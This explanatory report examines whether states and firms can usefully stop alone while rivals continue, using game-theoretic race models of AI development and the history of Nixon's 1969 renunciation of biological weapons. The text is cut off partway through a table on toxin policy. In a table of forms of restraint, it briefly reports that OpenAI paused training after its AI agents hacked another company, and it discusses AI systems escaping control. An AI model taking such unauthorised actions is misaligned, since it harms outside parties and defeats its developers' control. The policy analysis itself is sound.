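# Unilateral restraint by states and firms despite active rivals

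## What is race logic, and what counts as stopping alone?

Unilateral restraint means stopping, delaying or limiting an activity without an agreement that binds rivals to do the same. States, scientists and firms have all practised it. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 while the Soviet Union remained free to build them, and in 1974 biologists halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different organisms) that competing laboratories could have continued. The usual objection, which this report calls race logic, is that restraint achieves nothing because the dangerous work carries on elsewhere, and that whoever stops falls behind.

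The argument is older than the current worry about AI. In July 2002 Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, used it to defend arms exports. He said that if Britain closed its defence industry, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply" (quoted at the start of Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will*). The philosopher Jonathan Glover had examined the argument as individuals use it in 1975. *Making No Difference* (Pomona College, 2021) summarises one of his examples, in which a person thinks it would be better if nobody worked on chemical weapons, but also thinks that turning down the laboratory job would change nothing because someone else would take it.

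The argument is now made most often about AI. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Companies make the same point about each other. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist among them. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow", according to the text reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing everyone, but did not ask any company to slow down now. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders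 just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes two opposing replies. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "They could just stop," while the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves.

### The premises

Race logic has three premises:

1. Rivals will continue the activity whatever this actor does.
2. The activity gives whoever pursues it an advantage over whoever does not.
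3. Falling behind is worse for the actor than the danger of carrying on.

The conclusion is that stopping alone costs the stopper and prevents nothing.

The claim about what rivals will do "whatever this actor does" is hard to support, because it needs evidence of what they would do if the actor stopped. In October 2025 a group of public figures called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, responded by pointing to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites this response as an example of the case against a moratorium. But Alibaba made its plan while American companies were racing too, so the plan doesn't show what a Chinese firm would do if the United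 States stopped.

The advantage can range from a few sales to control of the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who reject the case for racing in *Against racing to AGI*, find that proponents of racing typically assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate every other state. AGI here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at all cognitive work. They also note that if AI gives no such advantage, losing the race is far less frightening, because the losers may eventually catch up.

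People who use the race argument tend to describe the danger of falling behind and skip the danger of the technology itself. Bessent went on: "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters." That gives the second danger no weight. An arms exporter might be able to defend this omission, since most of the harm from exported weapons falls on people in other countries. It is harder to defend for AI because, as Roussel and colleagues stress, a system that escaped control would threaten both its developer and the rival.

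The conclusion also combines two claims: that stopping leaves the stopper worse off, and that it prevents no harm. The first follows from the premises, but the second also requires rivals to cause all the harm the stopper would have caused, on top of their own. That is true of a weapons laboratory with one vacancy, where the next applicant does the same work, but not of many other harms. Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. No villager would notice one missing bean, yet every bandit takes a whole lunch, and Glover holds him responsible for that much. If one bandit stays at home, the village keeps a lunch, unless somebody takes his place. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worries about something worse than replacement. It wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others continued,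 the result could be a less safe world, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The replacement rate is how much harm rivals add when someone stops, and the premises alone do not determine it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of race logic is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed games of this type at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of a prosecutor who tempts two prisoners to confess, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Journalists now use the name too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied it to both AI companies and countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the version below, with A's payoff first in each cell.

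| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B stops, A gets 3 by stopping too and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by stopping and 2 by continuing. So A does better by continuing, whatever B does. Game theorists say that continuing strictly dominates stopping. B faces the same payoffs and also continues, so they get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by both stopping. Neither can improve its result by stopping alone, since its payoff would drop from 2 to 0.

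Only the order of the payoffs matters for this result, so the gaps between them can vary enormously. Continuing alone is best, followed by stopping together, continuing together, and stopping alone. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes an arms race with different rules, in which weapons cost one unit to build and a player who ends the round with more of them takes everything the other owns, worth ten units. A player who builds alone gains nine units, and one who goes without while the other builds loses ten. If both build, each spends one unit and gains nothing. The order is the same as in the table, but mutual restraint saves each player only one unit, while a player who stops alone loses nine more than by joining in. Someone who pictures the AI race this way will find proposals to stop first reckless.

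*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies race logic to AI companies. If competitors hold back, a company that accelerates may capture the entire market, and if they accelerate, a company that holds back becomes obsolete.

If A is sure that B will continue, the right-hand column of the table is enough to justify continuing, because 2 beats 0. The prisoner's dilemma adds the left-hand column, which the three premises do not cover. There 4 beats 3, so A would continue even if B stopped. B is in the same position, which explains why B will continue whatever A does. But it is awkward for a government to accept that it would race even if its rival stopped. A government that says it races only because its rival does is denying that 4 beats 3 in its own case, and if the rival feels the same way, the two are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman make roughly this claim about superintelligence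 in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), and call the situation a trust dilemma.

The arithmetic also assumes that B's choice doesn't depend on A's. Grace states this condition explicitly, saying that building is always better in a single round, assuming that one player's actions have no implications for the other's. If B is watching A and might copy it, comparing payoffs one column at a time is the wrong way for A to decide.

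### What a counterexample needs

A case of restraint counts against race logic only if a rival was able and free to continue, the actor gave up a real benefit, and no binding agreement was in force at the time.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects such cases and sets a similar standard. It looks for actors who might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. Race logic doesn't require this last condition about motive, since a government that stops because it fears for its own citizens has still stopped while its rivals continue.

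Agreements between rivals vary in how much they bind. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four schemes under which AI developers would pause after a model failed a safety evaluation. In one, pausing is voluntary; in another, the developers agree on it collectively; in a third, they share an auditor; and in the last, the law requires it. The voluntary scheme counts as unilateral restraint, and the legal one plainly doesn't. A collective promise that nobody can enforce is harder to classify, though a developer that kept it while the others broke it would in effect be stopping alone. A case can still count as unilateral if the rivals are in contact. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in September 2026 on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports, but the system doesn't oblige either country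 to slow down. At the same meeting, President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Restraint itself takes five forms.

| Form | What the actor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Goes ahead later or more slowly than it could | OpenAI paused model training in 2026 after its AI agents hacked another company |
| Moratorium | Halts for a time, usually until a question has an answer or rules exist | Biologists halted some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 |
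| Renunciation | Declares, with no end date, that it gives up a capability | The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 |
| Exit | Leaves a line of business it could have kept | A pharmacy chain stops selling cigarettes |
| Refusal of particular uses | Keeps the technology but will not supply it for some purposes | Anthropic sells its models but runs filters against their use for chemical and biological weapons |

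Some writers would not count all five. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas uses "restraint" only for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely, and treats delay as milder. That seems too strict for testing race logic, because a two-month delay gives up the whole lead if the nearest rival is two months behind. Refusing particular uses often requires the least sacrifice of the five, since a company loses little by turning away, for example, customers who want to make nerve gas.

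### Why celebrated cases often fall short

Grace's list of abandoned technologies includes geoengineering, human cloning and nuclear energy. Maas adds nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Both writers use their lists to show that technology is less inevitable than people think, and the lists support that point. But race logic is a narrower claim, and many of the entries are not evidence against it.

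Often an actor that seems to have stopped alone gave up very little. Maas concedes that in some cases the people who stopped thought the technology wouldn't work, would cost too much, or would duplicate something they already had. Other cases don't count because the actors stopped under an agreement, as when treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. In others, the actor had no rival in the relevant sense. Italy banned nuclear power while France went on generating it, but nobody was racing Italy to make electricity.

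Cases with huge benefits can also fail if the benefits would have gone to someone else. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reviews nuclear power, geoengineering, and covid vaccine trials that would have deliberately infected volunteers. Geoengineering might bring $1–10 trillion a year in benefits from reduced warming for $1–10 billion a year. The vaccine trials might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. AI Impacts' biggest doubt about all three cases is that it's unclear who could have captured the value. Pfizer, for example, might not have earned much more by selling its vaccine two months earlier. Regulators are blamed when they approve something that goes wrong and get little credit when it goes right, so they lost almost nothing by saying no, even though it harmed society a great deal.

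People stop most readily when they have little to lose by it, so a test that requires a real sacrifice will exclude the cases that are easiest to find. But the test can be applied too skeptically. Maas warns that when a state drops a promising technology because of its risks, observers later tend to conclude that it was never viable and that the state would have raced if it had seen a chance. It is fairer to judge a case by what the actor believed it was giving up when it stopped. Genetic modification of humans may come closer to passing the test. Grace points out that countries barely pursue it, without any explicit coordination, even though she thinks it would make them more competitive.

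### Three meanings of "acceptable"

Someone who says that a country or a firm found it acceptable to stop might mean that it gave up little by stopping, because it had another way of doing the same job or the advantage was small to begin with. This contradicts the premises about advantage and falling behind. In the table, A's payoff for stopping alone rises from 0 towards 2, and if it passes 2, continuing no longer dominates. Stopping for this reason doesn't necessarily make anyone safer, since the state may only be scrapping a useless weapon.

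They might mean instead that stopping reduced harm even though rivals carried on. This is compatible with all three premises and contradicts only the claim that stopping alone prevents no harm. The table cannot show this reduction directly because its payoffs cover only the players. An actor that cares about outsiders has to add the harm avoided to its own payoff, and may then choose to stop even if it has to give up a lot.

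Or they might mean that stopping led rivals to stop too, which contradicts the premise that rivals will continue whatever happens. If B stops because A did, A is choosing between 3 and 2, rather than between 0 and 2 as in race logic.

Blair's arms exports show how easily a unilateral stop could have a low cost, reduce harm or influence rivals without doing all three. Ending the exports would have cost little if the factories could have turned to other work. It would have reduced harm if foreign suppliers had replaced only part of what Britain sold, and it would have influenced rivals if another exporter had followed Britain's example. If another country had filled every order, the people those weapons were used against would have been no safer, even if British workers had moved to new jobs without hardship.

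## When can stopping alone be the better choice while rivals continue?

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. That can change if the activity can ruin whoever pursues it. If stopping is better when the rival has stopped, each side continues only for fear that the other will. If stopping is also better when the rival continues, an actor should stop whatever its rival does.

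### Continuing only out of fear

A stag hunt is a game in which each side wants to do what the other does. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while his partner chases rabbits goes hungry.

Grace turns her arms race into a stag hunt by adding danger. In the original game, building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten from the other. In the new version, if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose ten units, on top of what the builders spent. Otherwise, the original rules apply. These are the expected payoffs, with A's first.

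| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A continues | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Building alone now loses one unit on average, because the builder gives up one and has even odds of gaining or losing ten. So if B stops, A should stop. If B continues, A loses ten by stopping and only six by continuing, so A should continue. Stopping together and continuing together are both equilibria, so neither player can do better by changing its choice alone. Both would rather stop together, but they may still end up racing.

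An actor that is certain its rival will continue should race in a stag hunt, just as it would in a prisoner's dilemma. Let x be the chance, in A's view, that B will stop. A loses 10(1 − x) on average by stopping and x + 6(1 − x) by continuing. The two are equal when x is 0.8, so A should stop only if it is more than 80% confident that B will too.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a formula for how dangerous AI must be before the race becomes a stag hunt. Let W be the value of winning, D the size of the loss in a disaster, and p the chance that whoever builds superintelligence causes one. If B has stopped, A's expected payoff is 0 from stopping and (1 − p)W − pD from building. Stopping is better once p exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 50% if D equals W, 10% if D is nine times W, and 1% if D is 99 times W.

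The formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose the race, because nobody loses to a rival that has stopped. Bessent's fear of China pulling ahead therefore can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But each side will stop only if it is confident enough that the other will too, and the worse it would be to lose, the more confident it has to be.

### Endangering the builder

Grace also describes a "suicide race", in which building by either side is certain to destroy everything. A loses eleven by building, whatever B does. By stopping, A loses ten if B builds and nothing if B doesn't, so stopping is better in both cases. If the chance of ruin varies, her game is a prisoner's dilemma below 45%, a stag hunt between 45% and 90%, and above 90% a game in which A should stop whatever B does.

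A gains little by stopping, though. When B builds, A saves the one unit it would have spent on building but is still ruined, because one builder creates as much danger as two. The LessWrong essay assumes that only the winner's AI matters. In its basic model, stopping while a rival continues is as good as racing only if disaster is certain.

Stopping alone protects a state or firm much better when its own work adds to the danger. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) mentions the anthrax outbreak that a Soviet biological weapons laboratory caused in Sverdlovsk. A country without such a laboratory avoids that kind of accident even if every foreign laboratory stays open.

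It is less clear that AI works this way. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that people who want to win a race to superintelligence expect it to overpower the armed forces of a nuclear state. If they are right, a system that escaped control would threaten the state that built it, and rivals who anticipated such a system would have a motive to attack first. That is a good argument against racing, but stopping alone removes only part of the danger, because a rival's uncontrolled system could also destroy the state that stopped.

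Roussel and colleagues calculate when a state should pause even though its rival races. In their model, a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. When the winner takes everything and capability largely decides who wins, their formula implies that a state level with its rival should pause alone once catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival pauses too, 1.6 times is enough.

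A lead changes these thresholds a lot. If one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both behave alike, it should pause alone once catastrophe is 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The laggard shouldn't pause alone until catastrophe is 16.4 times as bad. So a leader can have good reason to pause even when the laggard has good reason to race.

But in this model, a state that pauses when the states are level still has an 18% chance of building superintelligence first, and if it does, it builds it safely. The whole benefit of pausing alone comes from that chance. A state that gave up the project entirely would lose that chance, so in this model it would always do better to race.

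Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that a leading firm can benefit from slowing alone, whether or not it wins the race. In their model, two firms develop a technology while safety research improves at a steady, slower pace. The risk of disaster depends only on how far the leader is ahead of safety research, so a leader level with that research can remove the risk for both firms by slowing to the same pace, until the follower catches up. Firms race when the risk is low, and may either race or restrain themselves when it is intermediate. When the risk is high, the leader gains by slowing briefly even if its rival never slows, because it values the safe period more than the part of its lead it gives up.

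In one example the risk is 0.9, just below the threshold of 1 above which slowing alone is more profitable. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit if it slows until the rival draws level, and 0.3448 if it races throughout. Slowing alone therefore reduces the leader's profits by only about 1.5%, and a firm that cared even slightly about outsiders might accept that loss.

However, builders may still race when the technology endangers them. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

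### A rule for adding up the effects

An actor that also cares about people outside the game needs to know how much harm it prevents by stopping, and how much of that harm its rivals put back. The following rule is this report's own aid for keeping those amounts apart, and it doesn't come from the literature. Stop if

(1 − r)H + qG > C

C is what the stopper loses by stopping, such as profit or security. H is the harm to others that it avoids causing, and r is the replacement rate, the share of that harm that rivals cause by taking over what it gave up. Stopping may also raise by q the chance that rivals stop, and G is the extra value if they do. C, H and G must be in the same units.

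Under race logic, r is 1 and q is 0, so the left side is zero and any cost is a reason to continue. Now suppose C is 10, H is 40, q is 0.05 and G is 60.

| Replacement rate r | Harm prevented, (1 − r)H | Influence on rivals, qG | Total | Result when C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 3 | 23 | Stop |
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 7 | Continue |
| 1.2 | −8 | 3 | −5 | Continue, even if stopping is free |

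In the example, stopping is the better choice only if r, the share of the harm that rivals would replace, is below 0.825. People who agree about the cost and the danger can therefore disagree about stopping if one expects rivals to replace 80% of the harm and the other expects 90%. If rivals would replace all of it, stopping is worthwhile only if it raises the chance that they stop by more than about 17 percentage points, over three times the 5 points in the example.

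The replacement rate, r, is the share of the activity that rivals take over multiplied by how harmful they are per unit compared with the stopper. If rivals take over 80% of the work and do 50% more harm per unit, r is 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2. Rivals can't take over much if they lack spare capacity or if customers would rather go without. Economists can sometimes use sales figures to measure how much rivals took over after a firm left a market. The difference in harm underlies a worry that Grace attributes to the blogger Scott Alexander, that reckless companies will develop the technology first if critics of AI mostly discourage the careful ones.

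What the stopper does next also affects r. Grace gives an example in which unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a rival puts all its effort into speed. A player that puts all its effort into safety has no chance of being first, compared with 50% if it took no precautions, but half the value of its safety work carries over to the rival. With the other numbers Grace chose, the player should go as slowly as possible, because it is better off if the rival wins fairly safely than if it wins unsafely itself.

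C can be negative if the activity endangers the actor pursuing it. A country that would be safer without its own anthrax laboratory should close it, even if no rival does the same and rivals go on to cause all the harm to others that the closure would have prevented. C already includes the danger to the country itself, so H must not also count it. The rule also treats r as fixed, but rivals may become more or less careful when someone else slows down.

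### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses how careful each competitor in an AI race will be. Many later models of such races build on it.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e is enmity, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

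Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls with more rivals or more enmity and rises with μ, since a team gains little by cutting safety when capability decides most races.

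Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. When μ is 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

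Surprisingly, knowing more about teams' capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to stay in contention, and teams that learn they are close cut corners to get past each other. But with μ at 1, two teams and enmity 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 56% when teams know only their own capability to 42% when they know everyone's. If teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding more teams reduces the risk, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

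When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's choice of safety level depends on Δ, its lead over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team has to choose a level just below s − Δ. Its payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win, so it stays behind as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. This is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken, and it allows the leader to take every precaution only if Δ is at least e.

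For example, a leader that is 0.3 ahead at enmity 1 can choose a safety level of up to 0.3 without losing the race, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. At enmity 0.5, it can go up to 0.6. If it chose 0.5 at enmity 1, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster would rise to 80%. Under the accounting rule, the leader would remove its own 70% risk and a rival would add 80%, a replacement rate of about 1.14. This is a precise version of Anthropic's fear that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

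There is some evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more. They chose unsafe development less when they were ahead, and more when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it. These findings come from exploratory analyses, and each participant's risk was private, so unlike a team in the model, no participant could ruin the other.

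### Objections to the model

The result about knowledge depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part, so a weaker team sometimes wins. In their model, knowing every team's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own if a small lead in performance nearly guarantees a win. Otherwise it is safer, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less, and this lowers the risk more than corner-cutting by closely matched teams raises it. Emery-Xu and colleagues also quote Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

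A large lead may not make the leader safe. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard that is not very capable or only moderately hostile leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford and co-authors also found that a wider gap makes the race more dangerous when the competitors are very hostile to each other.

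Roussel and colleagues say that their model, unlike that of Armstrong and colleagues, lets a catastrophe do more harm than a safe win does good. The two models differ less than this suggests. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity (e) is the loss from a rival's success divided by the loss from a disaster, with both losses measured from the value of winning. A team with enmity below 1 would therefore rather see a rival succeed than see a disaster. Making disaster worse while losing the race stays equally bad has the same effect as lowering e, which makes the teams more careful.

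A more serious limitation is that the teams choose their safety levels once and cannot respond to each other afterwards, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a dynamic version is possible. This matters because a team that sees its rival stop may stop too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can each stop permanently. If both are rational and see each other's choices at once, they stop by the point where a firm would no longer gain from continuing after its rival had stopped. If they learn of a stop too slowly, they may race until disaster. But when a firm is unsure whether its rival is rational, learning sooner can tempt it to wait for the rival to stop first.

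The model's most important omission for the question of stopping alone is the option not to build AI. Some team always wins, and if that team has taken every precaution, its AI is certain to be safe. The model therefore describes only how carefully to race, and a lead is valuable because the leader can use the extra time to make its AI safer. If nobody knows which precautions would work, even a long lead may achieve only a delay. The model also leaves out any effect of a team's safety work on its rivals' safety, which is what made going slowly the best choice in Grace's example.

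## Why did the United States give up biological weapons in 1969?

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons, although the Soviet Union remained free to make them. Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include this option. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of germs in war but not their production, and the United States hadn't ratified it. Whether the case counts against race logic depends on how much Nixon and his advisers thought they were giving up.

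### The arsenal

Scientists at Fort Detrick in Maryland had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War, and in 1953 the government built a plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas to grow bacteria for wartime use. *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), by the arms-control specialist Jonathan Tucker, lists the agents the army had by the late 1960s. Two were lethal bacteria, which cause anthrax and tularemia. Three were microbes meant to incapacitate people, which cause brucellosis, Q fever and Venezuelan equine encephalitis. The other two were toxins, or poisons that living organisms produce. The army loaded these agents into bomblets and spray tanks and kept them in refrigerated bunkers at Pine Bluff.

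The United States had only small stocks of biological weapons for use against people. In minutes of the meetings that led to the decision, reprinted in Mauroni's *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (2014), General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, measures these stocks "in terms of pounds, not tons". The stocks for use against crops were much larger. According to National Security Council staff, the army replaced 16 tons of decaying wheat rust a year at a cost of $800,000.

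The government had promised not to use lethal germs first, so it kept them to answer a germ attack with germs. It had made no such promise about the incapacitating agents. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented the Joint Chiefs in the review, suggested using one against an island, where it would give people a high fever for a week or ten days.

### From Dugway to the White House

Much of the pressure to change policy came from accidents and controversies over chemical weapons. In 1968 an open-air army test of nerve gas at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah killed 3,000 sheep grazing nearby, by Tucker's figure. Congressional hearings in the spring of 1969 drew attention to the dangers of storing, moving and testing such weapons (Wright 1990, in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*). The Senate Armed Services Committee then voted to cut all $16 million for offensive research on chemical and biological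 weapons. In August, amendments to the defence bill restricted open-air tests and barred the purchase of delivery systems for lethal agents. The *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (Interdepartmental Political-Military Group 1970) records that restrictions became law on 19 November. The biological programme would therefore have faced tighter limits even if Nixon had kept it.

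The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review before the Senate committee voted. On 30 April he wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that he was increasingly worried about the structure of the programmes, the policy behind them and the government's "public posture". Kissinger told Nixon that policy was uncertain and public concern was growing. On 28 May, in *National Security Study Memorandum 59*, Kissinger (1969) ordered the agencies to study the threat, the usefulness of the weapons and the alternatives, and to report by 5 September.

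The Pentagon missed the deadline, and Kissinger extended it to 5 October, according to the State Department's catalogue of the documents, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Military and civilian leaders in the Pentagon disagreed about what to recommend. The Joint Chiefs opposed declaring a no-first-use policy and wanted vigorous research on both offence and defence. Laird's office wanted biological research for defence only.

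Outside scientists contributed through the President's Science Advisory Committee. Wright names the committee among the sources of proposals, and Nixon thanked it in his announcement. Vincent McRae of the White House science office also took part in the discussions. He doubted that the military would choose biological weapons except in rare circumstances, because they took days to work and nobody knew exactly how people would respond to them.

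On 30 October, Kissinger questioned officials for an hour and a half, according to the minutes of the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969). He asked why the United States would need germs if it was using nuclear weapons. Vannoy said it would depend on how much destruction the country wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger asked whether an epidemic there might spread to Eastern Europe, and Vannoy replied that the population could be prepared.

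Kissinger then gave Nixon four options. The United States could keep both lethal and incapacitating weapons, keep only the incapacitating ones, continue offensive and defensive research without a usable arsenal, or limit itself to defensive research. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported the last option, and Kissinger recommended it.

### Wheeler's case for keeping the weapons

When the council met on 18 November, Wheeler said the weapons were mainly valuable as a deterrent. He added that if the Soviet Union attacked with germs anyway, the United States would have a modest ability to retaliate. Without that ability, it would need a massive conventional or nuclear response, and a nuclear response could escalate. Laird replied that biological warfare "does not have a deterrent quality". Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, pointed out that perhaps two weeks would pass before an attack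 took effect, and another two before the United States could retaliate. The council's staff doubted that the government could even identify the attacker.

Mauroni finds the argument from nuclear weapons insufficient. If an enemy used germs against American troops, he asks, would the president automatically escalate to nuclear war because he couldn't retaliate in kind? The objection is fair, but Nixon was keeping nerve gas, which acts much faster than disease, so the president would still have had an option between conventional and nuclear war. It would probably have worked better than germs, and DuBridge said he would rather turn to chemical weapons than nuclear ones.

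Wheeler also argued that the programme was cheap, at $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems. The council's staff thought that a full capability would require larger programmes and have "unacceptable" political consequences, with no military advantage to offset them. Low spending was a poor reason to keep weapons that caused trouble with Congress and allies and that commanders might never want to use.

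Wheeler's point about rebuilding was stronger. Pine Bluff could start production in 30 days, but Wheeler said that reactivating it after a closure would take two to three years. At the October meeting, Richard Pedersen of the State Department had asked whether drug factories could shorten this delay. Vannoy conceded that converting them in wartime might help, but said that developing the packaging and delivery systems would be as hard as producing the germs. The government responded by continuing defensive research, with enough work on offence to avoid being surprised by a new weapon. This would preserve some knowledge, though the agencies admitted that the country could lose expertise and facilities.

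Vannoy had also said that the delay would matter if a strict agreement limited nuclear weapons, because the United States might then face a strong Soviet biological arsenal with nothing to match it. But this argument applied only if the United States lost its nuclear fallback, and in 1969 it still had thousands of nuclear weapons.

Finally, Wheeler said that it was hard to verify what an enemy had, and nobody disagreed. The CIA had seen signs of Soviet and Warsaw Pact exercises with chemical weapons but none with biological ones, and the director of central intelligence, Richard Helms, planned to tell the council that American knowledge was "very limited". Nixon's advisers mostly thought that biological weapons would be of little use whether or not the Soviet Union had them. On that view, stopping was better in both columns of the earlier table, so they didn't need to know which column they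 were in. Had they been reasoning as if in a race, the same ignorance would have been a reason to keep building, because the rival might be ahead. Verification would matter for a treaty, in which the United States would give something up in return for a Soviet promise.

Later in the meeting, Wheeler said the chiefs did not "feel as strongly" about biological weapons as about chemical ones and would like a minimal research programme directed at defence. He had been the strongest opponent of stopping, but within two hours he had accepted most of what Laird wanted.

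### The announcement and the secret order

Nixon announced on 25 November that the United States would renounce lethal biological weapons and all other methods of biological warfare. He asked the Pentagon for plans to dispose of the stocks and said biological research would be limited to defensive measures, such as immunisation. He supported the aims of a British draft treaty against biological warfare but wanted changes to it. He told the public that the decision would not leave the United States open to surprise by an enemy that ignored "these rational restraints", because American intelligence would keep watching other countries.

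The secret order issued the same day, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), contained an exception that Nixon did not mention. Researchers could still study offensive aspects of biological agents if they needed to for developing a defence. As Wright points out, whether research was allowed therefore depended on its purpose rather than its results. An experiment allowed in one laboratory could break the rule in another. McRae later said that the order permitted all research short of engineering development, such as building spray tanks.

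The exception for defensive research was hard to avoid, because it is difficult to design a vaccine or detector without knowing what it must work against. But it made the promise harder for outsiders to check. Two months later Kissinger asked whether the other side could tell a defensive programme from a full one, and Vannoy said it couldn't without fairly full inspection.

### The argument over toxins

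Nixon's announcement did not mention toxins. The army made its toxins by growing bacteria, but a toxin is a chemical, since it is not alive and cannot reproduce. Officials who wanted to keep toxins could therefore say they belonged to the chemical programme, which Nixon had not given up. Members of Congress noticed the omission, newspapers reported a dispute between agencies, and on 31 December Kissinger ordered another study.

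The United States had almost no toxin capability to lose. It held less than 15 pounds of lethal toxins and 100 pounds of incapacitating ones, all for research, and the agencies' paper described this as a "token military capability". McRae called botulinum toxin, the lethal one then available, a poor weapon because a vaccine could protect troops against it. Vannoy still wanted to keep the option of toxin weapons, arguing that little was known about toxins and that they might turn out to be the best weapon the United States had.

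The officials considered three policies, each with its own difficulty.

| Policy | What the United States could do | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the option of all toxin weapons | Make toxins for weapons by growing bacteria or by chemical synthesis | It would look like preparation for biological warfare |
| Keep only the option of synthetic toxins | Make toxins for weapons by chemical synthesis | The finished poison would be identical, so critics would see a loophole |
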